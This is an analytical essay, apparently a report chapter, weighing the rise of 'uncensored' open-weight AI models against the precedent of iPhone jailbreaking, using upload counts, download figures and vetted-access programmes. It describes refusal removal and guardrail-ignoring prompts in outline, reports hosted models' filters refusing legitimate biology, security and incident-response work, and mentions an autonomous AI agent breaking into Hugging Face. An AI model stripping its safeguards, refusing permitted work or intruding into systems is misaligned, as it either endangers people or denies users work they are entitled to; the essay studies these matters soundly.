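The most recent count is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), published in September by 10a Labs, an AI security company. It covers uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that people use to label modified models, including terms in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 candidates, of which OpenAI's GPT-5 rejected 30 per cent as irrelevant.

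That left 3,471 original modified models, uploads in which somebody had deliberately altered a model's safety behaviour. Another 8,164 were repackaged copies, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers. The rest were 547 mergers of modified models with other models and 178 sets of harmful training data.

Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown. The search relied largely on names and descriptions, so it could easily miss a modified model whose maker did not advertise the change. 10a Labs did not look at other hosting sites or at models people keep private. Duplicates could also inflate the count, because the researchers counted each upload separately even when the weights were the same.

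A year earlier, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, had reported a much larger number of what they called uncensored models, 11,598 as of July 2025. They collected 17,104 candidates and trained a classifier on about 2,400 models whose status they already knew. The classifier used each model's description, the earlier model it was built from, and the training data used to build it, so it could identify models whose descriptions did not mention missing safeguards.

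Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, relied on keywords and found 8,608 uploads from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025.

| Study | Data up to | How it identified models | Total | Repackaged copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Descriptions and ancestry | 11,598 | 8,647 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Keywords | 8,608 | Included, not counted separately |
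| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Keywords, then sorting by GPT-5 | 3,471 originals | 8,164, counted separately |

Copies account for most of the apparent disagreement. Without the 8,647 compressed copies, the total from Lin and colleagues falls to 2,951, close to the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs found. The two figures are close partly by luck, because they cover different periods. Lin's data go back to March 2022, while 10a Labs' data start in 2024 and include a surge that began after Lin had finished.

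The studies also count different kinds of models. 10a Labs counted a model as an original only if somebody had deliberately weakened its safeguards. Lin and colleagues counted any model without adequate safeguards, including some whose developers had never added any. Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", which also matches models that somebody has tuned for fiction but whose refusals may not have changed.

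Tests suggest that the labels are broadly right. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 of the models, which complied 80 per cent of the time on average, compared with 19 per cent for five unmodified models. Lin and colleagues ran a similar test on 84 models and found 69 per cent compliance, compared with 23 per cent for models with safeguards. Many modified models evidently still refuse some requests. The 10a Labs count of 3,471 is the closest available figure for the number of deliberately modified models, and it is probably low by now.

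This figure is probably low because output was rising fast when the data ended. Over the 22 months before November 2025, people published about 89 original modified models a month. That November, a tool that automates the removal came into use, and the average over the next four and a half months was about 338. About 44 per cent of all the originals in the dataset date from those four and a half months. The number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

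10a Labs attributes 54 per cent of the originals published in early 2026 to the new tool. If that share is right, people using other methods were also publishing more than before, perhaps 150 a month, so automation does not explain the whole rise. But the tool's real share could be higher, because 38 per cent of the originals in the dataset have no sign of which tool their makers used.

Sokhansanj noticed growth slowing in mid-2025 and linked it to a shortage of notable new models to modify. The slowdown did not last. In May 2026, Michigan Public's NPR story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models modified by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. That total almost certainly includes copies, since two months earlier 10a Labs had found only 3,471 original modified models of every kind.

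Producers mostly modify the models that ordinary users already run. According to 10a Labs, models of Chinese origin rose from 1 per cent of new uploads in early 2024 to 55 per cent by the second quarter of 2025, largely because Alibaba's Qwen models had become widely used. About 41 per cent of the uploads have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card. Most of this activity involves models much smaller than the largest that developers release.

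### Why 179 million downloads are not 179 million users

Download figures look like the obvious way to get from models to people. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads for each model they identified, which gives a total of:

11,598 models × 15,461 downloads per model ≈ 179 million downloads

Much of this total has nothing to do with modification, so its size alone doesn't show that modifying models is a mass movement far larger than phone jailbreaking was. The ten most-downloaded models account for about 85 million downloads, nearly half the total. Seven of those ten are original releases by the organisations that trained them: three models from the French company Mistral and four older ones from the research group EleutherAI (GPT-J and three versions of GPT-Neo). Lin and colleagues included them because they judged that the models lacked safeguards. These seven account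 for about 73 million downloads, and excluding them leaves roughly 107 million.

The average is also much higher than the download count of a typical model, since fewer than 8 per cent of the models had more than 10,000 downloads.

The remaining 107 million downloads came from fewer than 107 million people. Hugging Face does not publish downloads per user, but Sokhansanj points out that someone who runs a model on a new device or a newly rented cloud machine has to download it again. One person may also try a dozen models, or several compressed versions of the same one.

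Some downloads involve no person. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied the whole of Hugging Face and found that outdated software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses. In its example, a popular program for running models downloads a small, old model as part of its automatic tests. Such downloads may well have inflated the figures for GPT-Neo, whose smallest version shows 5.7 million downloads.

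Download counts can also understate the number of users, because a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Lin and colleagues describe a chat service with more than 14,000 active users that ran on two repackaged models. They also found that a third of their models were available on five other hosting sites, whose downloads Hugging Face does not record. The 179 million is therefore not a reliable upper limit on the number of users.

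Sokhansanj's total, from data collected two months later, was 43.1 million, about a quarter as large. It leaves out nearly 10 per cent of the uploads, for which no download figures were available, but that can't account for such a difference. Two studies of roughly the same thing can differ this much because the total depends so heavily on whether a few very popular models are included.

Freeman had given the same warning about download counts in 2009, and his warning about internet addresses also applies to AI. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet every day for a year for computers whose owners had left Ollama, a program for using AI models on one's own machine, open to outsiders, often by accident. They recorded 152,137 addresses, but only about 16,000 were active on the last day. More than a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day. Using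 the yearly total as the number of such computers would therefore exaggerate it more than ninefold.

Freeman could count users more accurately because every phone with Cydia identified itself when it contacted his servers to look for new programs and updates. A downloaded model works without an internet connection, so neither its developer nor the person who modified it learns whether anyone is using it.

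### Producers, redistributors and everyone else

Premise 2 of the argument from precedent, that a few skilled people remove the restriction and package the result for others, is better supported than the prediction about scale. Modified models reach their users in much the same way that jailbreaks reached iPhone owners in 2007.

10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that produce modified models and at least 1,011 that redistribute them. Only 24 per cent of the producers also redistribute, and the two groups do not appear to coordinate. Redistributors take models that producers have posted publicly, and some convert models on request, so they respond more to users' requests than to what producers release.

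Production is spread across many accounts. Of the producers, 61 per cent published only one modified model, and the 22 most active accounts made 31 per cent of the originals. Redistribution is much more concentrated. Three accounts published 52 per cent of the copies, and one of them alone published 36 per cent. These three may not be independent, since the owner of one claims to belong to another's team.

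Redistributors made an average of 2.4 copies of each original, but they copied some far more than others. About 1,800 copies, more than a fifth of the total, came from one producer's 192 models. Many other originals presumably had no copies. Popular models end up in many places, and copies can remain available after the producer or the website removes the original.

Repackaging is an ordinary service in open-weight AI and did not develop to serve modified models. Longpre and colleagues describe intermediaries who compress and adapt other developers' models. One community that does this accounted for 16.4 per cent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, more than any company that trains its own. One of the three largest redistributors of modified models converts almost any model, and modified ones make up only 6 per cent of its output.

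It is harder to tell how much users depend on the copies. Sokhansanj found that compressed versions made up 47.5 per cent of uploads but only 10 per cent of downloads, which suggests that most people download the full-size version. However, the largest redistributor alone accounted for 21.5 per cent of downloads in the same data, which is hard to reconcile with the 10 per cent figure. That figure is probably too low, because Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels and treated unlabelled uploads as full-size.

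Evidence from software developers suggests that easier packaging helped spread the use of modified models. 10a Labs counted new public programs built to work with these models. The number rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the automated removal tool appeared, and coincided with improvements to Ollama, which lets a user download and start a packaged model with one command. Installer had made programs similarly easy for iPhone owners to install.

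iPhone owners had to jailbreak their own phones, even if a tool automated most of the steps, and a failed attempt could stop the phone from working. Someone who downloads a modified AI model gets one that another person has already altered, so using it takes no more skill than using an unmodified model and carries no risk of breaking the computer. In this respect, modification can probably spread more easily than the iPhone precedent suggests.

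Jailbreaking iPhones and modifying AI models also differ in how many skilled people the work requires. A single jailbreak served every iPhone with the same firmware, but somebody has to modify each new AI model separately, which helps explain why there are more than a thousand producers. The automated tool has reduced the expertise they need, and its users seem more inclined to continue. About 49 per cent published only one model, compared with 69 to 75 per cent of those who used methods based on retraining. In Premise 2's phrase "a few skilled people", both "few" and "skilled" are becoming less accurate for AI models.

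### What share of open-weight use is modified

Modified models are a tiny fraction of the models on Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues compared their 11,598 modified models with a total of more than 700,000, or about 1.7 per cent, but that total was a year older than their own data. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million models, and 11,598 is about 0.6 per cent of that. Sokhansanj's 8,608 modified models, out of more than 2 million, are about 0.4 per cent.

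These percentages are not comparable with the 6 to 12 per cent for phones. Flurry estimated a share of devices in use, whereas these are shares of models uploaded, whether or not anyone uses them. The totals for Hugging Face also include image generators, speech recognisers and many other models that never had refusals to remove. Longpre and colleagues excluded more than half of the site's models from their analysis because each had fewer than 200 downloads.

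Download counts come a little closer to measuring use. Sokhansanj notes that all the modified models together had 43.1 million downloads, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one standard, unmodified Qwen model. The 43.1 million is not directly comparable with the 2.2 billion downloads that Longpre and colleagues analysed, of which it would be 2 per cent. Sokhansanj used raw download counts, while Longpre and colleagues had removed repeat downloads, and their total again covers every kind of model.

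In October 2025 Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, where developers rent access to many companies' models, and found one uncensored model among 529. This count is weak evidence about private use, because people can run uncensored models at home.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study with the internet-scanning company Censys, examined computers running Ollama that were open to the internet. Of 175,108 such computers, at least 201 (about 0.1 per cent) gave their models standard instructions to ignore safety guardrails. This is a minimum, because the researchers could see only some of the instructions. It also measures the use of these instructions rather than modification. The owner of a model whose refusals have been removed from its weights does not need such instructions, and so might never appear in the count. The 175,108 is a cumulative total of the kind that Xu and colleagues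 showed to be inflated, and SentinelLABS saw 36 per cent of the computers only once.

All of this evidence suggests that modified models account for a small minority of open-weight use, probably smaller than jailbreaking's share of iPhones around 2010, but none of it is good enough to support a percentage. The figures omit users who modify a model and never upload it. They also don't count requests made to a model after it is downloaded, which may run to thousands per download.

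Hugging Face could make a better estimate from its internal logs. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work there, used those logs to count downloads, with at most one per user per day. The same method could measure what fraction of users download modified models, but not how many of them go on to use one.

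## Why people remove restrictions

The argument from precedent assumes that people want what a restriction withholds. Download counts cannot test this assumption, because someone may download a modified model to write a novel, run a scam or just see what it does. iPhone jailbreaking is a good guide to the demand for modified models only if iPhone owners had similar reasons for removing restrictions.

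People remove restrictions for three main reasons. Some want a function the product lacks, such as the games and voice recorder that owners of the first iPhone wanted. Others want to do something the product can already do but its maker forbids. Still others want to avoid paying, for example by running a paid program without buying it, or to hide what they do from the maker.

People may remove a restriction to add a missing function or to allow a forbidden use. These motives are easy to confuse, but one way to tell them apart is to ask what the user gains from removing the restriction alone. A newly jailbroken iPhone could do almost nothing extra until somebody wrote a program for it, while a model without its refusals immediately answers requests it used to refuse.

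### What phone owners wanted from Cydia

Jay Freeman's 2009 comment to the Copyright Office describes what iPhone owners installed from Cydia and why Apple kept those programs out of the App Store. It had been open for months by then, so people still wanted these programs when they already had an approved source of software.

Freeman gave the most space to software he had written himself. Cycorder recorded video with the phone's camera, and four months earlier he had estimated that it had hundreds of thousands of users. Apple let outside programs take still pictures through its own interface but gave them no direct access to the camera. WinterBoard changed the phone's wallpaper, icons and sounds, using thousands of themes designed by other people. It needed access to protected system files and had to insert itself into every running program, which Apple forbade. Veency let owners control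 the phone from a computer. Developers used it to demonstrate their apps to audiences, and others used it to type text messages on a full-sized keyboard.

Other companies sold programs that blocked calls, tracked stolen phones or played video ringtones. One sold a camera program for $7.99 and was preparing a flash attachment for it. The attachment could work only with jailbroken phones, because Apple did not let App Store developers use the phone's hardware connector.

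Most of these programs added a missing function, since a jailbreak was of no use until somebody wrote them. But the functions were missing because of Apple's rules. The camera could evidently record video, and Apple had left Cycorder without an answer for months. The rules mostly limited what a program could access inside the phone, and did not restrict what owners filmed or whom they called.

Apple did have some rules about content. Freeman complained that it had rejected any program with the word "fart" in it, then accepted one that became the most popular in the store. Morrison reported in *The iPhone App Market That Apple Doesn't Sanction* that a start-up was planning an unauthorised store for adult material. Its customers would have wanted to get around a rule about permitted use, much like someone who wants sexual fiction from a model that refuses to write it.

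People could have more than one motive for tethering, which means using a phone to connect a laptop to the internet. In summer 2008 NullRiver, the company behind Installer, got a tethering program into the App Store. Fortune's *iphone trouble in the app store* (2008) reports that Apple removed it on 1 August, briefly restored it and then removed it for good. AT&T's terms forbade unauthorised tethering. An owner who used one of the two tethering programs on Freeman's list instead gained a function and broke AT&T's rule, and may also have got more use out of a data plan than AT&T had intended.

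### How many jailbreakers ran pirated programs

Freeman's comment does not mention piracy. The exemption he supported covered only lawfully obtained programs, so he had no reason to bring it up. The usual figure for piracy on jailbroken phones comes from Pinch Media, whose software showed iPhone developers how people used their apps. Some developers had noticed more users than their sales could explain, and Pinch began checking for jailbroken phones. By October 2009 it had data from about 4 million of them, and 38 per cent had run a pirated app, according to AppAdvice's *How Bad Is Piracy In The App Store?* (2009).

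Neither the 38 per cent figure nor the "one in ten" figure can apply to the people who jailbroke the first iPhone in 2007, when there were no App Store apps to pirate.

The estimate could be too low or too high. Pinch thought it was too low because pirates sometimes disabled the company's tracking. Its chief executive, Greg Yardley, told Game Developer that about 8 per cent of the iPhone app market used Pinch's software, so the company would have missed anyone who pirated only apps without it. But pirates tended to install apps in bulk, which made their phones more likely to have one that Pinch tracked, so the sample may have included too many pirates.

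Pirates often said they were trying apps before buying them, since the App Store had no trial versions. Pinch found that about 7.4 per cent of people who used the free "Lite" version of an app went on to buy the full app, compared with only 0.43 per cent of pirates. The comparison is not quite fair, because pirates already had the full app and so had less reason to pay. Even so, a seventeenfold difference makes their explanation hard to believe. Piracy was most common in China, Russia, Brazil and Mexico and least common in the United States, Britain and Japan, which suggests that many pirates were unwilling or unable to pay.

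Pinch also warned, as quoted in Softpedia's *Pinch Media Talks Piracy in the App Store* (2009), that a person who jailbreaks a phone "is not necessarily an individual that steals applications". Even an owner who ran a pirated app may have jailbroken the phone for a reason other than piracy.

People can have more than one motive for modifying a device. *Outlaw Community Innovations* (Schulz and Wagner, 2008) surveyed 2,256 visitors to two websites for people who modified Microsoft's Xbox games console. Almost 95 per cent had installed an unofficial media centre for playing films and music, and the paper concluded that people modified the console mainly to gain functions. Yet 66 per cent of those who only used other people's modifications said that playing pirated games was an important or very important reason, as did 58 per cent of those who wrote code. The average respondent owned 53 games,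 of which 13 were originals.

The respondents were volunteers from enthusiast websites, so these percentages may not hold for all Xbox owners. But many of them evidently both tinkered and pirated, so it is hard to divide jailbreakers into honest tinkerers and pirates.

### What people do with modified models

People have little reason to modify an open-weight model to avoid payment, because anyone can download the original for free. Some users evidently pay to be rid of refusals, since 10a Labs found at least one company that charges for access to modified models. People who want to avoid detection can run a model at home, where its developer cannot see their requests. But an unmodified model run at home offers the same privacy, so avoiding detection does not by itself explain why people remove refusals.

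The most systematic evidence of how people use modified models comes from the software they have built around them. The company 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended a modified model, and classified each by what it did. General-purpose chatbots made up 37 per cent, while security tools and document-processing programs made up 16 per cent each. The rest included coding tools and programs for sexual role-play or stories.

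10a Labs also classified every application by intent. It labelled 411 (25 per cent) explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous, meaning they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The two classifications overlap, so a malicious application might be a security tool, a chatbot or something else. Only nine of the applications were dedicated malware generators.

The 25 per cent counts applications as malicious if their purpose was hacking or fraud, or if they produced content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". That wording might cover sexual fiction as well as a scam script, so the figure can't be read as the share of users with criminal aims. The results include no category for harmless applications, so a program that sorts somebody's documents could at best be classed as ambiguous. As in its count of models, 10a Labs relied on one automated classifier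 and did not check the results by hand.

The sample also covered only public code. Criminals have good reason to keep their programs private, which would make the true share of malicious applications higher. But most people who chat with a modified model at home never publish an application, so their purposes don't appear in the data. GitHub's search returned no more than 1,000 results per query, so the count probably missed many applications in Chinese and Japanese.

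The classification almost certainly understates the demand for fiction and sexual content, because it counts applications and a person who wants an erotic story needs only an ordinary chatbot. Only 92 applications, about 6 per cent, were for sexual role-play or storytelling. *State of AI* (2026), which analysed use of the model-rental service OpenRouter, found that role-play accounted for more than half of all open-model use there, ahead of programming. That figure includes storytelling and games and covers open models in general, so it does not show that most of these users wanted refusals removed. But people clearly do use sexual content to advertise modified models. When Lin and colleagues searched for such models, their terms included "NSFW" ("not safe for work") and "lewd".

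News reports describe uses that a survey of public code would miss. Michigan Public reported that several people on the social network X had used modified models to make pornography. When someone on a cybercrime forum wanted to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, another member recommended a tool for removing them. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. The same report mentions legitimate uses, including security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. These accounts show a wide range of purposes but not how common each one is.

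Some users object to refusals in general. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) analysed discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running models on one's own computer, and recorded 34 remarks about censorship. Twenty-six said that models should not be censored. One of these claimed that uncensored models reason better, in which case removing restrictions would improve a model as well as free users from a rule. The other eight said that uncensored models give a more accurate picture of people, both good and bad. These remarks come from people keen enough to post on a specialist forum, and many others who download the models may just be irritated by refused requests.

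### The objection to a few companies setting the rules

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, a programmer whose work has made it easier to remove refusals from AI models, defends removing them on principle. He told NPR that AI processes and retrieves information, much like a search engine, and that criminals use it because it is a tool. He objects to "this very small set of entities" deciding what is acceptable, which he says creates a stifling intellectual climate. He also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, their power will become permanent.

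Phone jailbreaking offers a closer precedent for this argument than for most uses of modified models. Freeman blamed the iPhone's restrictions on "the controlling attitudes of the people who are releasing them", and presented Cydia as a catalogue that nobody controlled centrally. Both men object to a company continuing to make decisions about a product after handing it over.

Weidmann's concern about who decides has some support. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested how models from different parts of the world answered questions about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The pattern of outright refusals and omissions varied with the model, the language and the political setting. The researchers called for more ideological diversity among models and more openness about moderation. Someone asking about a politician therefore has good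 reason to care which company trained the model. Removing refusals would solve only part of the problem, though, because a model that stops refusing may still leave out the same facts.

Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, is less worried about the information modified models provide than about their encouragement. He described models that responded to a bomb plot in a bubbly tone, as if it were a great idea, and asked what this might do to somebody with no other social contact. The search-engine comparison is weak on this point because a search engine mostly leads people to pages that others have written, while a chatbot writes a reply to the person asking and can keep the conversation going for hours.

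Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice tests models for AI developers, takes a position between the two. He expects people to use modified models for "great things and terrible things", and counts security research and catching criminals among the legitimate uses. Hunter also accepts that police might need such models.

The disagreement is largely about which refusals to remove. Someone may think that a few companies have too much influence over political speech and still want every model to refuse to help build a bomb. The popular removal methods don't distinguish between these refusals, since they aim to suppress refusal in general. Objecting to governments and large companies having abilities that other people lack doesn't necessarily support removing restrictions, since one remedy would be to restrict the powerful as well.

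### Does removing a refusal create anything new?

Research on user innovation is more favourable to people who modify products. *Democratizing Innovation* (von Hippel, 2005) emphasises "lead users", whose needs are ahead of the market and who expect to benefit greatly from a solution. They often build what they need before any manufacturer sees a reason to sell it. Manufacturers can then learn from their prototypes, and von Hippel concludes that society is probably better off when both users and firms innovate.

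Von Hippel and Paradiso applied this research to hackers in *User Innovation and Hacking* (2008), published in the month the App Store opened. They listed eight studies in which between 10 and almost 40 per cent of users had developed or modified products for themselves, from surgical equipment to mountain bikes. They explained that users know their own needs best, while manufacturers know more about technical solutions. Users therefore tend to invent new functions, and manufacturers tend to make familiar products faster or more reliable.

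Many iPhone programs fit this description well. *The Implications for Law of User Innovation* (Fisher, 2010) gives the example of a program that someone devised and wrote to track which songs the owner skipped and choose others to suit the owner's mood.

Removing a refusal makes it easier to reach whatever the model learned about chemistry or sex during training, but adds no comparable function. *Harnessing the Hackers* (Flowers, 2006) describes a closer parallel. The video game Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas already contained locked sexual scenes, and its rating changed to adults only once players could unlock them. By contrast, the players who made Counter-Strike in 1999 built a new game out of an existing one. It became so popular that the original game's developer bought it and hired the lead creator.

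Flowers coined the term "outlaw innovation" for changes that users make in defiance of a manufacturer's limits or the law. He found that the idea of the lead user fits only some of these users. Others behave more like a subversive group that wants to break the manufacturer's boundaries, and the internet gives them disproportionate influence. This second description seems a better fit for people who remove refusals on principle, because they often want something the developer has already considered and rejected.

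Removing restrictions can still lead to new inventions. The removal methods are one example, and their inventors often publish them freely, as von Hippel's lead users do. People also build new applications around modified models, though not all are very original. 10a Labs examined security tools and malware generators and found conventional programs whose malicious features came from their instructions, connected tools and interfaces, without any further change to the model.

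The people who make a modification may also have different motives from the people who use it. Of the Xbox owners who wrote code, 96 per cent told Schulz and Wagner that they did it for fun and 86 per cent that it was an intellectual challenge. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Tapping Into the Underground* similarly describes such innovators as driven by "utility, curiosity and occasionally even anger". If the people who modify AI models have similar motives, their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what the people who download the models want.

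Whether novelty matters depends on why one wants to protect modification. Von Hippel defends it for the economic value of what users add, and the possible losses he considers are commercial, such as a printer company selling less ink. Fisher thinks the strongest argument is that modifying things helps people flourish, whatever it does for the economy. That argument could cover a writer who uses a modified model creatively, even though the modification itself isn't new. But it is harder to apply when one person's creative freedom puts someone else at risk.

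### A nurse, a novelist, a penetration tester and a fraudster

The same lock can affect people with very different purposes. Von Hippel describes printer makers who stop customers from refilling ink cartridges. This blocks people who want cheaper ink, as well as people who want to use special inks for fine photographs or food colouring to print pictures on cakes. Motives are much harder to separate when the restriction is a refusal trained into an AI model, as four imaginary users illustrate.

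Suppose a nurse asks a downloaded model for the maximum safe dose of a drug, and the model refuses. The obstacle is a rule about permitted use, because removing the refusal would be enough to get an answer, though the nurse might call it a missing function. The nurse may agree with the rule for the general public and want only an exception. But the nurse needs a correct dose, and removing the refusal would not make the model's answer more accurate, so a published drug reference would be safer.

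A novelist who wants a brutal murder scene is also trying to escape a rule, but probably thinks the rule is wrong for everyone. The result could be an original book, and the scene can be convincing without instructions that would work in real life. A model that refuses the whole scene because of its subject therefore refuses more than it needs to.

An organisation pays a penetration tester to break into its computers and report the weaknesses. The tester may need the same code as a criminal and ask for it in the same words. The client's permission makes the work legitimate, but a downloaded model can't check whether the tester has it. Secrecy is also poor evidence of bad intent, because a tester has good reason to avoid being observed when the client may not want its weaknesses passing through another company's servers.

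A fraudster who wants a script for scam calls has two of the motives, to escape a rule and to avoid detection. Modifying the model removes the rule, and running it at home avoids detection. In some cases the fraudster might not need a modified model, because a message that pretends to come from a bank can look like an ordinary business letter.

All four could download the same modified model, whereas an iPhone owner's choice of program gave at least some indication of motive, since a call blocker and a pirated game serve different purposes. Apple could add video recording to the phone without giving pirates anything they wanted. But an AI developer that relaxes a refusal for the penetration tester also does so for the fraudster, unless it can tell who is asking.

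## Whether an approved channel reduces the demand

Jailbreaking remained popular after the App Store opened in July 2008, which suggests that some iPhone owners wanted more than programs. The Next Web reported that Cydia surged in popularity after Apple released the phone software that introduced the store. By April 2011, Cydia had about seven times as many weekly users as Freeman had reported in 2009. In mid-2011, two million people jailbroke their devices through a single website in two days.

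These totals do not refute premise 3, that a vendor can reduce unofficial modification by opening an approved channel. Apple was selling more phones every year, so the number of jailbroken phones could grow even if most owners never jailbroke theirs. The later share of roughly one in ten does not confirm the premise either, because nobody counted jailbroken phones in the year before the store opened. It is more useful to ask which of users' wants the store met and what happened to the rest.

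### Wants the App Store did not meet

The App Store offered programs that followed Apple's rules, but it didn't help owners who wanted to change the phone's own software or use another carrier. Many people jailbroke their phones only to unlock them, and Apple met that demand separately by signing up more carriers and, in 2011, selling unlocked iPhones in the United States.

AT&T caused some of the other gaps. The Next Web attributes the delays in picture messaging and tethering to the carrier's worries about its network. AT&T enabled picture messaging on 25 September 2009 and tethering in June 2010, but jailbroken phones had both first. Many owners then kept using unofficial tethering programs to avoid paying AT&T's charge. An approved channel that charges a fee can lose users even when the vendor doesn't object to what they want to do.

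### Why jailbreaking later declined

By July 2018, Engadget thought there was "little need" to jailbreak an iPhone any more. It gave no figures, and there is no good baseline for measuring a decline. The Next Web estimated in 2011 that more than 11 million devices were jailbroken, but it got that number by assuming a rate of 5 per cent across the 221 million devices Apple had sold.

One explanation is that Apple kept adding what jailbreakers had wanted. iOS 5, released in 2011, added less intrusive notifications, a camera that opened from the lock screen and syncing over Wi-Fi, all of which jailbroken phones already had. Shortly before announcing it, Apple hired the developer of an unofficial notification program that closely resembled the new design. The Next Web concedes that Apple had probably planned many of these features anyway. Who thought of them first doesn't matter for premise 3,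 because owners have less reason to jailbreak for a feature they already have.

Jailbreaks also became harder to produce. The Next Web expected jailbreak developers, who had limited time, to fall behind as updates became more frequent. A flaw that lets people jailbreak their own phones may also let them break into a stranger's, as the web jailbreak of 2007 had shown, so whoever found one could sell it instead of publishing it. In 2015 the exploit broker Zerodium offered $1 million for a way to jailbreak Apple's latest software through a web page.

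Owners meanwhile had more to lose by staying on old software. The best evidence is that the jailbroken share of devices halved after each firmware release and then recovered, as Freeman described in 2011. Many owners evidently gave up a jailbreak to get Apple's new features, then jailbroke again once they could do so on the new software. If Apple's features had satisfied them, the share should have stayed down. So at least until 2011, the difficulty of jailbreaking current software, along with any loss of interest, kept the share down.

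Engadget adds that people who wanted a more customisable phone could buy an Android phone. All four explanations are plausible and there is no data to distinguish between them, so the decline cannot be credited to the approved channel alone. The two explanations that depend on updates apply poorly to AI, because a downloaded model keeps working without them.

### Checking the person instead of the program

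Apple could review a program once and let every owner install it. An AI developer cannot approve an answer for everyone when both a penetration tester and a fraudster might want it, so vetted-access programmes check who is asking. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's programme moved the company's effort from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses the most sensitive abilities. At the time, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

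Anthropic began more narrowly, giving Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself, only to selected partners. Its successor, Mythos 5, also went to a small group in June 2026. By the autumn, later Mythos models were open to anyone who qualified under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, including individuals. OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak and describes two levels of access.

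| Level | Who can apply | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
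| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing, including with GPT-5.6 Cyber |

An individual applying to Anthropic's program must show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic says an outside firm, Persona, holds the document image and any selfie. Members must normally let Anthropic keep their data so it can watch for misuse. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in.

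Organisations that want to do offensive work must disclose much more. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. The firm then needs separate approval to use Claude on a client's behalf. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest level.

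A freelance penetration tester can therefore join either programme but cannot apply for the level that covers exploit writing. Approved users can still be refused. Anthropic forbids extortion and mass destruction of data at every level, and both companies warn that their filters may block permitted work.

### Requests that no programme covers

Anthropic's programme relaxes only its cybersecurity safeguards, so it doesn't help biologists. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) gave AI models legitimate biology tasks based on published methods. The models refused some of them, mostly because of the providers' filters, which seemed to react more to alarming vocabulary than to the task's risk.

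Sexual fiction should be easier to approve, since an age check might be enough. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults starting that December, but the company later postponed the change. Fine-tuning services, which train a vendor's hosted model further on a customer's examples, are a poor way to get a model that refuses less, because the vendor can reject training material.

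A vendor can also reduce demand by refusing fewer harmless requests from all users, much as Apple added features to every phone. Buyers have begun to get figures on these refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on both answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones.

The vetted-access programmes do not help someone who wants to run a model at home, because they cover only models on the vendors' servers. An owner of the first iPhone could use the App Store on the same phone, but someone whose downloaded model refuses a request can use these programmes only by switching to a different model, providing personal details and giving up private use.

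### People the programmes refuse or put off

OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff cannot overturn a rejection or explain the checks behind it. It has also removed some individuals' access because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, but did not promise to readmit them. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but it says high demand is slowing Red Team reviews. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

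Some people never apply for approved access. In the blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), techtipsy, an engineer, describes asking Claude to look for easy security improvements in a product the engineer worked on. Claude found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objected to waiting days for approval, handing over identity documents and giving up control of the data, and used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on European servers instead. Anthropic says that customers can review code and patch known issues without joining its programme, so the filter had probably made a mistake.

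Hugging Face had a more urgent need after an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems in July 2026. Staff wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but this meant submitting real attack commands, which the hosted models' filters blocked. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers, which also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house.

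A two-week review is too slow to help during a break-in, and Hugging Face advised other defenders to have their own model ready beforehand. It added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Hugging Face and the engineer each found an open-weight model that would do the work as released, and neither reported modifying anything.

### What happened when Fable 5 disappeared

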